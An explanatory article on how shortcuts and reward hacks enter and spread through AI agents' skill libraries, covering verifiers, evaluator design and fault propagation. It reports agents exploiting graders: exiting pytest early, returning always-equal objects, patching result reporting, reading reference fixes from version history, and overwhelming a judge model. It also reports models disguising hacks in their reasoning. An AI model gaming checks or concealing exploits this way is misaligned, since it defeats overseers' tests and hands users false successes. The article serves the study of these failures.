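# How shortcuts and reward hacks spread through the skill libraries of AI agents

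## What is a skill library, and how could it store a cheat?

A skill library is a persistent store of procedures that an AI agent can reuse on later tasks. An agent here means a language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a line of code or a click on a web page, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. When an attempt at a task succeeds, some agents save the procedure as a skill, in the form of code, written instructions or both, and retrieve it when a similar task comes up. If the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded is weak, the library may end up storing a procedure that only appeared to succeed.

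*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy (the code or text that does the work), a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. A skill differs from a tool, such as a web search, which is a single fixed operation; from a plan, which normally lasts for one session; and from an ordinary memory, which records what happened rather than how to act. None of a skill's four parts guarantees that its policy works. For libraries that change over time, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) adds three fields to each skill's record: how to edit the skill, how to verify it, and which earlier version it replaces. A library's admission gate is the set of tests that a candidate skill must pass before the agent can use it.

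Research on such libraries is recent. Of the 124 papers that Li's survey covers up to the end of May 2026, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026.

### Voyager, the origin of the design

One of the two papers from 2023 set the pattern. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. The agent ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and had no goal beyond discovering as many different things as possible. It works in a cycle:

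1. A curriculum module, which is GPT-4 with its own prompt, proposes the next task (crafting a wooden pickaxe, say) from the agent's inventory, its surroundings and its list of past successes and failures.
2. Voyager searches the library for the five stored skills closest to the task and puts their code into the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task, and the program runs in the game.
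4. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's state after the run, including inventory, equipment, health and hunger, and returns a verdict of success or failure.
5. After a failure, the game's messages, any program errors and the critic's advice go into the prompt for another try. Four rounds without a pass end the task, and Voyager logs it as failed.
6. After a pass, Voyager adds the program to the library and the curriculum proposes something new.

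When Voyager adds a new skill to the library, a smaller model, GPT-3.5, reads the code and writes a description of at most six sentences. Voyager turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and stores the program under it. When Voyager faces a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game and gives GPT-4 the five programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the combined text. The coding prompt includes an instruction to reuse these programs as much as possible and a warning that the function GPT-4 writes will be used to build more complex ones.

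Without the library, Voyager's discoveries tended to level off in the later stages of a run. Wang and colleagues also cleared the inventory, started a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager solved each of them in an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with its library, against 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, a general-purpose program that breaks goals into subgoals, which failed all twelve of its attempts at these tasks on its own but succeeded in four with the library. A stored procedure, whether useful or a cheat, could thus outlast the run that produced it and pass to an agent that had no part in writing it.

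A cheat could get through at step 4, because the critic judges the state in which the program left the agent but does not receive the program as input. In one worked example in the critic's prompt, the task is to kill a zombie and the inventory contains one piece of rotten flesh, which zombies drop. The model answer is that the agent killed one. A hypothetical program that took rotten flesh out of a chest would leave the same inventory and pass, and GPT-4 could be given that program again whenever the curriculum called for a fight. Wang and colleagues mention the opposite verification failure, in which the critic does not recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider. Their experiments measured exploration and progress rather than shortcuts.

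*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager verifies only that a skill completes its own target task before storing it. The loop never checks whether the skill harms performance on other tasks.

### What skills look like in 2025 and 2026

Many later systems also store skills as executable code, as Voyager does. *SkillWeaver* (2025) describes web agents that propose a skill, practise it on a site, turn the attempt into a Python function, and then test and debug it. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, Agent Skill Induction, which adds the new functions to the agent's list of available actions, so the agent can call `search_product` as readily as it can click. The information stored with the code has also grown. The robot-learning system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*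 (2026) stores each skill's source code with its preconditions, expected effects, dependencies, origin, and counts of uses and successes. New skills start as "experimental", and the system can demote a verified skill after sustained poor results.

Other systems store skills as text. Agent Workflow Memory, which Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compare with their own method, turns successful attempts into written step-by-step workflows and places them in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. Shang and colleagues study a similar library. After each round of tasks, a language model condenses the records of the attempts into short notes, each with a name, a trigger condition and some guidance, and the notes are in the agent's context from the start of every later round. This step is called distillation, which here means writing a new skill from records of past attempts,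 with the existing skills available for reference. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means training one model on another's outputs.) Text is easy to move from one model to another, but it is hard to test because it can't be executed, so a test can only measure whether an agent does better after reading it.

Since late 2025, a common format has combined the two. Anthropic introduced it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* on October 16, 2025, and published it as an open standard that December. Each skill is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes the same kind of folder. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, it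 loads every skill's name and description into its context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). It loads the full instructions only when it activates the skill, and the scripts only when it needs them.

People write many of these folders by hand, but agents write them too. Anthropic advises users to have its model Claude capture successful approaches in a skill as they work on a task together, and hopes eventually to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Nous Research already offers Hermes Agent, which creates skills when it solves hard problems and loads them automatically for similar tasks. The open specification leaves quality checks to whoever runs the library. The validation command it documents checks the metadata and naming rules, so a correctly formatted folder with a useless script would pass.

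Skills that agents write for themselves may hurt their performance. Jiang and colleagues cite results from the benchmark SkillsBench, in which human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average and self-generated skills lowered them by 1.3 points. They attribute the loss to incorrect or overly specific advice. However, the averages do not separate honest mistakes from cheats.

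### Bugs, shortcuts, reward hacks and false positives

The verifier determines whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a test suite, a program, a language model acting as judge, or the agent itself. A bad skill can get past it in several ways.

An ordinary bug is a mistake in a procedure that does attempt the task. The Voyager paper's appendix contains one in the skill `craftWoodenPlanks`, which checks the inventory for a log and mines one if it finds none. It doesn't check again after mining, so the value for the type of wood is still empty and the crafting step fails. If the inventory already contains a log, the skill makes the planks, so a pass in that case reflects a completed task.

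A shortcut, intentional or not, satisfies the verifier in the case tested without doing the intended task in general. In an example from Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, an agent searches a shop's customer reviews for the word "satisfied" and reports the answer, 2. A function that always returned 2 would also answer that question correctly. The grader would be right to accept the answer, but the function would be useless for any other search term.

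A reward hack is a shortcut that passes by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Early prototypes of *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for computer-using agents, included a grader that gave credit if a spreadsheet existed at the right location, so an agent could get credit by creating an empty file. The project's current pipeline automatically rejects such graders. Stronger agents find subtler flaws. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks and found that the hacks clustered around a few recurring weaknesses. The main one was that agents could find reference solutions in a code project's version history.

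Luo and colleagues use a stricter definition than the one above. They call any pass that does not reflect the intended ability "unearned", but they count it as a reward-hacking violation only if there is evidence of a concrete mechanism, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. Intent is reasonable to consider when judging a model's conduct, but it matters less for a library. Once an agent has stored "search the version history for the fix", the instruction will work the same way next time, whatever led the first agent to it.

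Their figures also suggest how many cheats could be available for a library to store. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, they looked at the tasks that two Anthropic models had both passed and found violations on 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. The newest models had far lower rates, with 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in their settings, including access to the network and to version history, so the percentages describe particular combinations of model and benchmark, not fixed traits of the models. The study did not store the solutions as skills, but a library that relied on the same graders would have counted all those passes as successes worth keeping.

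A false-positive skill is one that the library admitted even though it does not do what its description promises. The cause can be a shortcut, a reward hack or a bug that the test missed. `craftWoodenPlanks` is a false positive if its description promises to fetch a missing log. Sometimes only the test is at fault. Agent Skill Induction checks new functions by replaying the original attempt with the functions in place of the steps they are meant to cover. In the reviews example, the last step of that attempt sent the answer "2" to the user. If the replay had kept that step, it would have delivered the right answer even if the new search function was broken. Wang and colleagues therefore cut off everything after the last call to a new skill and make the agent finish the task again. False positives also occur in practice. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) gave Voyager screenshots and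 building tasks, and its critic passed 20 of 50 builds, of which 18 were real successes.

Skills that an attacker plants are a different problem. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace for agent skills and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic recommends guarding against such attacks by installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest. This advice helps little with a shortcut that the agent wrote on the user's machine while trying to complete the user's task, because the source is trusted and nobody meant any harm. The only fault is that a check passed work it should have rejected.

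### What it would mean for an exploit to spread

Experience changes an agent's memory and skill library but not its language model. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as π_L(· | M, A), where L is the model, M the memory and A the library. Li's survey also covers skills stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and systems that periodically train a library's contents into the model. Those can change behaviour through the weights, and they fall outside the question here.

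When a model's weights are fixed, an exploit it discovers during one task is lost when the context ends unless it is saved in the store. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework for describing such agents, warned that letting an agent write to its own procedures is significantly riskier than letting it record facts or events, because it can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

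Fixed weights also make it possible in principle to test whether a library spreads a shortcut, by comparing the same model on the same later tasks with and without the suspect skill. If the model uses the shortcut more often with the skill present, the shortcut has spread to later tasks. The comparison is needed because training may already have inclined the model to hack weak graders, and if it does so just as often with an empty library, the library has not spread anything. A shortcut can also spread to later skills, because an agent that distils a new skill with the old one in view may copy the shortcut into it. The original skill and everything written or built with it in view then form a lineage, and the shortcut may survive in a descendant after someone deletes the original.

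## What does a skill check test, and which bad skills pass it?

A verifier checks only part of an attempt, so a bad skill passes when its fault lies outside that part. Li calls verification the selection pressure on a library because it determines which of an agent's programs and notes are kept. Jiang and colleagues argue that verifying skills on admission, rather than writing them, is now the main obstacle to reliable self-improving libraries.

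A verifier can wrongly reject a skill that works or wrongly accept one that doesn't (a false-positive skill). Wrong acceptances lower its precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and wrong rejections lower its recall, the share of real successes that it accepted. Low recall wastes effort on repeated attempts, but low precision does more lasting damage to a library, because a pass ends the attempts and makes the skill available to later tasks.

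### What each kind of verifier observes

The simplest verifier checks only that a program runs without errors. When Wang and colleagues compared AutoGPT with Voyager, they had AutoGPT treat a subgoal as complete if its code raised no error. A program that walked to the wrong place and did nothing there would pass. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a stricter check for skills built from scientific resources, which must run with the inputs and outputs they declare. If live data are unavailable or expensive, a skill must also accept synthetic data and produce stable outputs. This last test does not try to approximate the full task, so a function that always returned the same wrong number could pass it.

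Other verifiers, such as Voyager's critic, check the end state. The critic doesn't receive the state from before the run, so it can't identify what the program changed. For mining and smelting tasks, its prompt limits the check to the inventory. GPT-4 has some information about this when it writes the code, because the coding prompt includes a note that the completeness check depends on the final inventory.

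Checking each action reveals more than checking only the final state. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars and other apps on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a human-written reference sequence. It can distinguish an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and corrects it from one that gets it right the first time, even though both runs end in the same state. But it also wrongly rejects some runs, for instance when an agent sends the right message through a different app from the one in the reference. The method needs a reference for every task, which an agent exploring on its own, like Voyager, does not have.

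A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. Li describes such checks as precise but narrow, because passing one test does not prove that a skill will work elsewhere. A language model that writes the tests may get the expected values wrong, or check only the format of an answer it cannot work out.

A language model acting as judge can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether an email makes the right request, but its verdicts can be unreliable. Froger and colleagues labelled 450 agent runs by hand as successes or failures and gave them to two verifiers, both using Llama 3.3 70B. The action-by-action verifier consults the model only about flexible details such as wording. The other puts all the actions and criteria into a single prompt and asks the model for a verdict. This single-prompt judge had a precision of 0.53, meaning that nearly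 half the runs it accepted were failures, and a recall of 0.83. The action-by-action verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a newer one might judge better, but the comparison did not include newer models as sole judges.

A judge can also be misled by what it reads with the code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on programming tasks with an exploitable grader, then examined the reasoning the models wrote alongside their hacks. Two Qwen models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and a Llama and a Gemma model did so in nearly all. In a separate test, language models reviewed code before delivery, and most let more hacks through when told that the code had passed the default tests.

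Finally, some libraries admit a skill before they finish evaluating it, then judge it by how well it serves later tasks. Li notes that this approach is realistic and takes few resources, but that harmful or misleading skills may enter the library before enough evidence accumulates.

### What Voyager's experiments show about its critic

Wang and colleagues tested the value of Voyager's critic by removing it. GPT-4 then wrote a program for each task, refined it for three rounds and moved on to the next task. Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items, the largest drop from removing any one type of feedback. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic's role in deciding when to start a new task and when to retry the old one.

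The experiment shows that Voyager benefits from having a critic, but it does not measure how often the critic is right, and the paper gives no error rate elsewhere. A critic that wrongly passed one task in ten might still help the agent discover many items.

The verification failure the paper reports, the overlooked spider string, is a wrong rejection. Voyager can recover from wrong rejections because it retries the task and the curriculum can propose it again later. After a wrong acceptance, Voyager adds the task to its list of completed tasks, and the paper describes no later step that retests the stored program.

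### Four ways to pass without a working skill

In the simplest case, a bad skill passes because the goal was already met before the program ran. Under the critic's prompt, a full hunger bar counts as success in an eating task, so an agent that started with a full bar could pass with an empty program. In another example from the prompt, nearby farmland and wheat count as success in planting a wheat seed, and an existing field would provide both. The curriculum takes the agent's state into account, which makes such tasks less likely, but the critic cannot rule them out. Comparing the state before and after the run would catch the empty program.

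A program can also pass by luck if it happens to run in a favourable state. One skill in the Voyager paper's appendix, `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one, although Voyager's coding prompt warns against strong assumptions about the inventory. The agent may not be carrying an iron pickaxe the next time it uses the skill.

A skill can also pass a check by luck because the language model may succeed with the same instructions in one run and fail in the next. *VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 three times on each task from two skill benchmarks while keeping the skills fixed. With skills from Skill-Creator, Anthropic's tool for writing and improving skills, 39.5% of runs succeeded, but the agent succeeded in all three runs on only 24.6% of tasks. So about 38% of the successful runs were on tasks that the agent failed at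 least once with the same skill. A library that stored skills after one successful run would accept these unreliable skills along with the dependable ones.

In other cases, the skill contains values fitted to the test. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained wrote the expected answers directly into their code. Repeated revision may have a similar effect without any intent to cheat. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises skills until they pass tests written by a language model. On SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning tasks, the average score was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds fitted the skills too closely to the tests. The differences are small, but revising a skill until it passes favours changes that fit those particular tests. Running the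 skill on new inputs can expose this kind of fault.

The remaining false positives are skills that exploit the grader. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of their verifier, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no meaningful answer. This text overwhelmed the language model that judged the messages, so the verifier passed them. A general check on the style of the messages stopped the exploit. To find this kind of exploit, an auditor needs a different grader rather than new inputs, because the exploit can work on any task that the original grader marks.

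### Leaky and strict evaluators

Hu and colleagues built such a second grader for Python programming tasks. Their default grader uses pytest, a common testing program. They call it leaky because it runs the agent's code and loads the agent's files in the same process that decides the result. They study three known ways to exploit this. A submission can end the test run before it records any failures, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or change how pytest reports results.

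The strict evaluator loads the solution in an isolated process, without pytest. It calls the required function on the same test inputs, converts each answer to text and compares it with the expected text. If the code ends the process early, it gives no answer and fails. An object written to compare as equal to everything has no advantage, because the evaluator compares text. The evaluator also never loads the files that could change the reporting.

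A submission *s* counts as a confirmed reward hack if it meets three conditions:

1. A detector finds at least one of the three known mechanisms in the code: D(*s*) ≠ ∅.
2. The leaky evaluator passes the submission: E_leaky(*s*) = 1.
3. The strict evaluator fails it: E_strict(*s*) = 0.

The detector alone cannot confirm a hack, because the code it flags may never run, have no effect, or be unnecessary because the solution is correct anyway. A disagreement between the evaluators is also insufficient, since the strict one may fail a submission for reasons unrelated to the three mechanisms. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand, covering two of the mechanisms, and found that all 400 labels were correct.

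That audit shows that the rule raises few false alarms, but it does not measure how many hacks the rule misses. The rule does not count exploits outside the three mechanisms. It also misses hard-coded answers, because the strict evaluator uses the same test inputs as the leaky one, so a program that looks up the expected answers passes both. Finally, the rule does not count a correct program that contains an unnecessary exploit. This makes sense when counting undeserved passes, but a library that stored the program would also store the exploit.

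### An audit of tests written by a model

OpenSkill, a system described by Yan and colleagues, illustrates a more ordinary kind of false positive. It starts with only a task description. An agent writes skills using documentation and other web material, and a separate language model session writes the tests. The test writer can open the files the agent produced, but not the agent's code or conversation. It recomputes the expected answers from the task's inputs or uses facts it can look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the final evaluation.

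Yan and colleagues compared the verdicts of the two sets of tests on 84 tasks from SkillsBench. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed model-written tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed model-written tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The verdicts differed on 33 tasks, and in 25 of those the model-written tests accepted a wrong result. Of all 84 results, 41 (49%) were correct. Keeping only the results that passed the tests would have raised that share to 56.9% (the tests' precision) and kept 80.5% of the correct results (their recall).

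Of the 25 wrong acceptances, 23 were at least partly correct. Twelve were near misses, with an average accuracy of 81% on the hidden tests, which give no credit unless every test passes. Another 11 had an average accuracy of 52% and included well-formed files with wrong numbers. The remaining two, one in a search for similar chemicals and the other in translating code, were entirely wrong. Yan and colleagues do not identify any of the 25 as an exploit of the grader. A near miss might still make a useful skill, but an agent that reused it would have no warning about the cases in which it fails.

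In five of the eight wrong rejections, the model-written tests did not work at all, mostly on unusual tasks such as repairing a build system. In the other three, the result passed 89–97% of the tests but failed one or two that were too strict.

For 15 sampled tasks, a language model judged that the model-written tests addressed 120 of the 135 purposes of the hidden tests. But a test with the right purpose, such as checking numerical accuracy, can still accept a wrong number. The missed purposes included the benchmark's checks against cheating, so this verifier was weakest at catching reward hacks.

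Yan and colleagues conclude that the model-written tests track true outcomes closely enough to gate skill generation on their own. That conclusion seems too generous for a permanent library, in which 25 of the first 58 skills would have been false positives by the benchmark's standard. OpenSkill uses the tests mainly to guide revision, and the agent receives the last version of a skill even if the skill never passed every test.

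### Testing skills on altered tasks

A skill may pass its original task without a shortcut or hack and still be too narrow to reuse. To measure this, Liu and colleagues made 233 variants of 81 SkillsBench tasks. Some variants change only the form of the inputs or outputs, such as file paths and field names. Others replace the data, such as the list of dependencies in a software project that the agent must audit. Others change requirements that depend on each other. In one original task, the agent finds the largest object in a 3D scan and calculates its mass. In the variant, it must first exclude objects made of unlisted materials or outside a given region.

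Liu and colleagues created the skills on the original tasks and did not revise them for the variants. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the methods they tested. They ran the original tasks twice, and the last column shows the difference between the two results.

| Skills from | Original tasks | Variants | Change | Gap between the two original runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No skill | 41.7 | 41.1 | −0.6 | 8.1 |
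| CoEvoSkills | 49.4 | 36.6 | −12.8 | 6.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 62.8 | 53.8 | −9.0 | 0.9 |
| SkillLearn | 55.1 | 57.8 | +2.7 | 1.4 |
| SPARK | 38.8 | 42.3 | +3.5 | 4.3 |

On the variants, CoEvoSkills, which develops skills and a model-written verifier together, fell below the agent with no skill. SkillEvolver, which revises skills after they fail in use, had added about 25 points to the agent's score on the original tasks and still added about 12 on the variants. SkillLearn, which looks for missing or inaccurate instructions in a skill, did not fall. Neither did SPARK, which writes skills from attempts that the environment has verified, but its skills had not helped on the original tasks. Three other methods lost between 2 and 3 points.

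The falls for CoEvoSkills and SkillEvolver are larger than the gaps between repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the skills contained shortcuts, because honest advice that is too specific to one task would produce the same result, and Liu and colleagues did not examine the skills for exploits. The results by type of variant are mixed. CoEvoSkills did worst when the data changed, scoring 9.5 points below the same agent without skills, as one would expect if its skills contained values fitted to the original data. But SkillEvolver's skills helped most on those same variants. The experiment does show that a skill can work well on the task it was written for and be much less useful on similar tasks.

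### Why weak checks do most harm on hard tasks

The share of bad skills in a library depends on the agent's attempts as well as the verifier. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of honest solutions, 90% of exploits and 5% of failures, which are attempts that neither solve the task nor exploit the grader. Suppose also that an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones, and uses an exploit in ten attempts from each set.

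| | Easy tasks: attempts | Easy tasks: stored | Hard tasks: attempts | Hard tasks: stored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest solutions | 60 | 54 | 10 | 9 |
| Exploits | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Failures | 30 | 1.5 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 64.5 | 100 | 22 |

Exploits make up 9 of the 64.5 skills stored from the easy tasks, or 14%, and 9 of the 22 from the hard tasks, or 41%. The verifier and the number of exploits are the same in both cases. The difference is that the hard tasks yield far fewer honest solutions to dilute the exploits. If H, E and F are the numbers of honest solutions, exploits and failures, and *h*, *e* and *f* are the rates at which the verifier accepts them, the exploits' share of the library is

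*e*E / (*h*H + *e*E + *f*F).

To bring the share on the hard tasks back down to 14%, the verifier would have to accept only about 21% of exploits instead of 90%.

If ordinary failures are also included, 59% of the skills stored from the hard tasks are false positives, compared with 16% from the easy ones. Retries make this worse, because a verifier that accepts 5% of failures will pass at least one of four failed tries about 19% of the time if its mistakes are independent. In practice they may not be, since an agent that gets feedback after each try can adjust its work to suit the verifier.

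In the extreme case, a task has no honest solution. Voyager's curriculum occasionally proposed such tasks, including crafting a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. Any pass on that task would be a false positive, even if the critic rarely made mistakes.

Hu and colleagues came close to this extreme in some of their training runs. They used difficult competition problems, described the three exploits in the prompt and rewarded the models for passing the leaky evaluator. The leaky pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, and almost all the passing submissions were reward hacks. Telling the models not to hack delayed and somewhat reduced the hacking but did not prevent this result. The models had few honest solutions to submit, and training also made them attempt exploits more often. An agent with fixed weights would not learn to hack more often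 in this way, but if it faced problems this far beyond its ability, a library that relied on the leaky evaluator would still have few honest solutions to store.

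## How does a stored skill reach later tasks, and how often?

A stored skill affects later tasks only when an agent reuses it, which can happen in three ways. A later program can call the skill, an agent that finds it in the prompt can imitate it, or a language model can write a new skill with the old one in its context. Each route leaves different traces, so a record that shows a fault spreading through calls may miss one that spreads through copying.

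### Calling, imitating and distilling

When an agent calls a stored skill, the skill's code runs unchanged. Voyager, Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, builds complex skills that call simpler ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also reuses skills by calling them, in a simulated set of apps called AppWorld. For each task, the agent writes a function, calls it immediately, and saves it if it runs without an error. On later tasks, the agent receives a selection of saved functions and can call one instead of writing its own. If the function fails to run, the agent rewrites it and tries again, but it does not rewrite a function that runs and returns a wrong answer.

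An agent imitates a skill when it reads the skill as an example and produces something similar. Written instructions can only work by being read, since there is no code to call. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied a similar process, in which agents retrieve records of past tasks and the solutions they gave. Their three agents answered questions about hospital records, planned the path of a car and identified network attacks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Some of that correlation would appear without copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar answers. But the agents also tended to repeat mistakes in the records they retrieved, which is harder to explain without copying.

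The remaining route is distillation. Shang and colleagues describe how a library grows in this way with the rule

M_r = M_(r−1) ∪ G(S_r), where S_r ~ π(· | M_(r−1)).

- r is the number of the current round, in which the agent attempts a batch of tasks.
- M_(r−1) is the library at the end of the previous round, and M_r is the library at the end of this one.
- S_r is the set of new skills that the model writes from this round's attempts.
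- π is the distillation process. The expression S_r ~ π(· | M_(r−1)) means that the new skills are a random draw whose probabilities depend on the old library. With different old skills in view, the model would tend to write different new ones.
- G is the admission gate, which takes the new skills and returns those that pass. If G is the identity function, it returns all of them, and the library has no gate.
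- ∪ is the union of two sets. The rule adds skills to the library and never removes any.

The old library appears twice in this rule. In M_(r−1) ∪ G(S_r), it carries over into the new library. In π(· | M_(r−1)), it shapes the new skills before they reach the gate, so a fault can pass from an old skill to a new one.

An old skill can also shape a new one indirectly. The agent has the old skills in its context during each round, so the records of its attempts may contain actions that a faulty skill recommended. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for when a model reads the record of an attempt influenced by a faulty rule and writes a new rule that repeats the error. This can happen even if the model never sees the old rule. They found an association between earlier and later rules, which fits this account but does not establish the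 cause.

The ungated agent in Shang and colleagues' study first improved and then got worse as its library grew. Its whole library was kept in context, so each new skill joined the lineage of every earlier skill, even those it took nothing from. A lineage therefore shows only where a fault could have spread. Lineages are usually impossible to reconstruct, because existing libraries do not record which skills were in context when a new one was written.

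### A loader that always returns 1,000 rows

An invented example shows how the routes differ. A shop sells one product for $20 and keeps a file of each month's sales. An agent has to write a skill, `load_sales`, that reads a month's file into a table. The shop made 1,000 sales in March, and the verifier checks only that the table for March has 1,000 rows.

The agent's first version skips four damaged lines and returns 996 rows. The agent then adds code that copies existing rows if there are fewer than 1,000 and removes the extra rows if there are more, instead of repairing the damaged lines. The function now passes, and the library stores it with the description "loads all sales for a given month".

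Next, the agent writes `monthly_total`, which calls `load_sales` and adds up the prices. The verifier compares the result for March with the shop's accounts. Both show $20,000, so this skill passes too.

Finally, the agent writes `forecast`, which calls `monthly_total` for the last five months, fits a straight line to the results and extends the line by a month. The verifier calls `monthly_total` for the latest month and requires the forecast to be within 10% of that total.

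| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | June forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real number of sales | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | |
| Real total | $16,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 |
| Rows from `load_sales` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Result of `monthly_total` | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The shop's sales are growing by $2,000 a month, but the skills' results don't show that growth, so the forecast is 23% too low. The forecast still passes because the verifier compares its $20,000 with another $20,000 from the same faulty source. If the verifier had used May's total of $24,000 from the shop's accounts, it would have rejected the forecast for being 17% below that total.

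The error gets harder to see at each level. Anyone who compares April's table with April's file will notice that 100 sales are missing. `monthly_total` returns a single number, so to find the error there, someone would have to add up the sales by another method. For `forecast`, there is no correct figure to compare with until the end of June, and even then a miss of 23% could look like an ordinary forecasting error. Reading the code of `forecast` would not help either, since it fits the line correctly and does not mention 1,000 rows. The five identical totals are a clue, but in a shop with many products at different prices, the totals would differ.

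A record of calls would expose the fault if it included each function's inputs and outputs. It would show that one forecast led to five calls of `load_sales`, which returned 1,000 rows every time even though the files it read had 800 to 1,200 lines. It would also show that the verifier for `forecast` relied on `monthly_total`, so the check was not independent. A list of which skills depend on which would be less useful because it would give no reason to suspect `load_sales`. It would only identify the skills to recheck once someone did.

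Suppose the agent has to load the shop's stock records, and a search of the library returns `load_sales`. The stock files have a different format, so the agent can't call the function. It writes `load_stock` and copies the lines that force the table to 1,000 rows, as if they were a standard step. The record of calls doesn't link the two functions. A log of retrieved skills would show that `load_sales` was in the prompt, but not that the agent copied from it.

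At the end of the round, a language model reads the attempts and the existing skills and writes a note: "Before analysing a table, bring it to 1,000 rows." The shortcut has become advice for any table. Hiding `load_sales` from the model might not have prevented this, because several recorded attempts adjusted a table to 1,000 rows and passed.

If someone now repairs `load_sales`, the monthly totals and the forecast will be right the next time they run, but `load_stock` and the note will stay wrong.

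### How often agents open the skills they have

All three routes require the skill to be in the agent's context, or at least callable. With `SKILL.md` folders, agents decide which skills to open based on their names and descriptions, and several 2026 studies found that they often open none.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 tasks from SkillsBench. People had written skills specifically for these tasks, some of them close to step-by-step solutions. The researchers made the skills progressively harder to obtain. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time.

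| Skills available | Tasks passed | Runs that opened any skill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task-specific skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | – |
| Task-specific skills, model decides | 51.2% | 62% |
| Search of the public pool plus the task-specific skills | 40.1% | 44% |
| Search of the public pool alone | 38.4% | 16% |
| None | 35.4% | 0% |

With only the public pool to search, the model opened no skill in 84% of runs, and its pass rate was three percentage points higher than without skills. The two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower in this setting than without skills. Part of the difficulty was finding the right skill, as the best search method placed about two-thirds of the task-specific skills among its top five results.

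An agent can open a skill without benefiting from it. When Kimi could choose among the task-specific skills, it opened skills in 86% of runs and passed 38.9% of tasks, about the same as the 38.5% it passed when it had to load them all. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark by Han and colleagues that Li's survey covers, 39 of 49 public software-engineering skills brought no improvement and three made results worse.

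Larger libraries make the problem worse. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, started with 38 combinations of task and model in which a skill had raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points, then added other skills to the library. The pass rate was 8 points lower with 52 skills than with a library of helpful skills only, 14 points lower with 102 and 21 points lower with 202.

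To find out why, they sorted the runs by whether the agent had opened no skill, only helpful skills, or at least one unhelpful skill. The overall pass rate can fall because the share of runs in each group changes, because pass rates within the groups fall, or both. At 202 skills, changes in the shares accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost. The other 7 came from lower pass rates within groups, which might reflect the longer list of skills in the context, though this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

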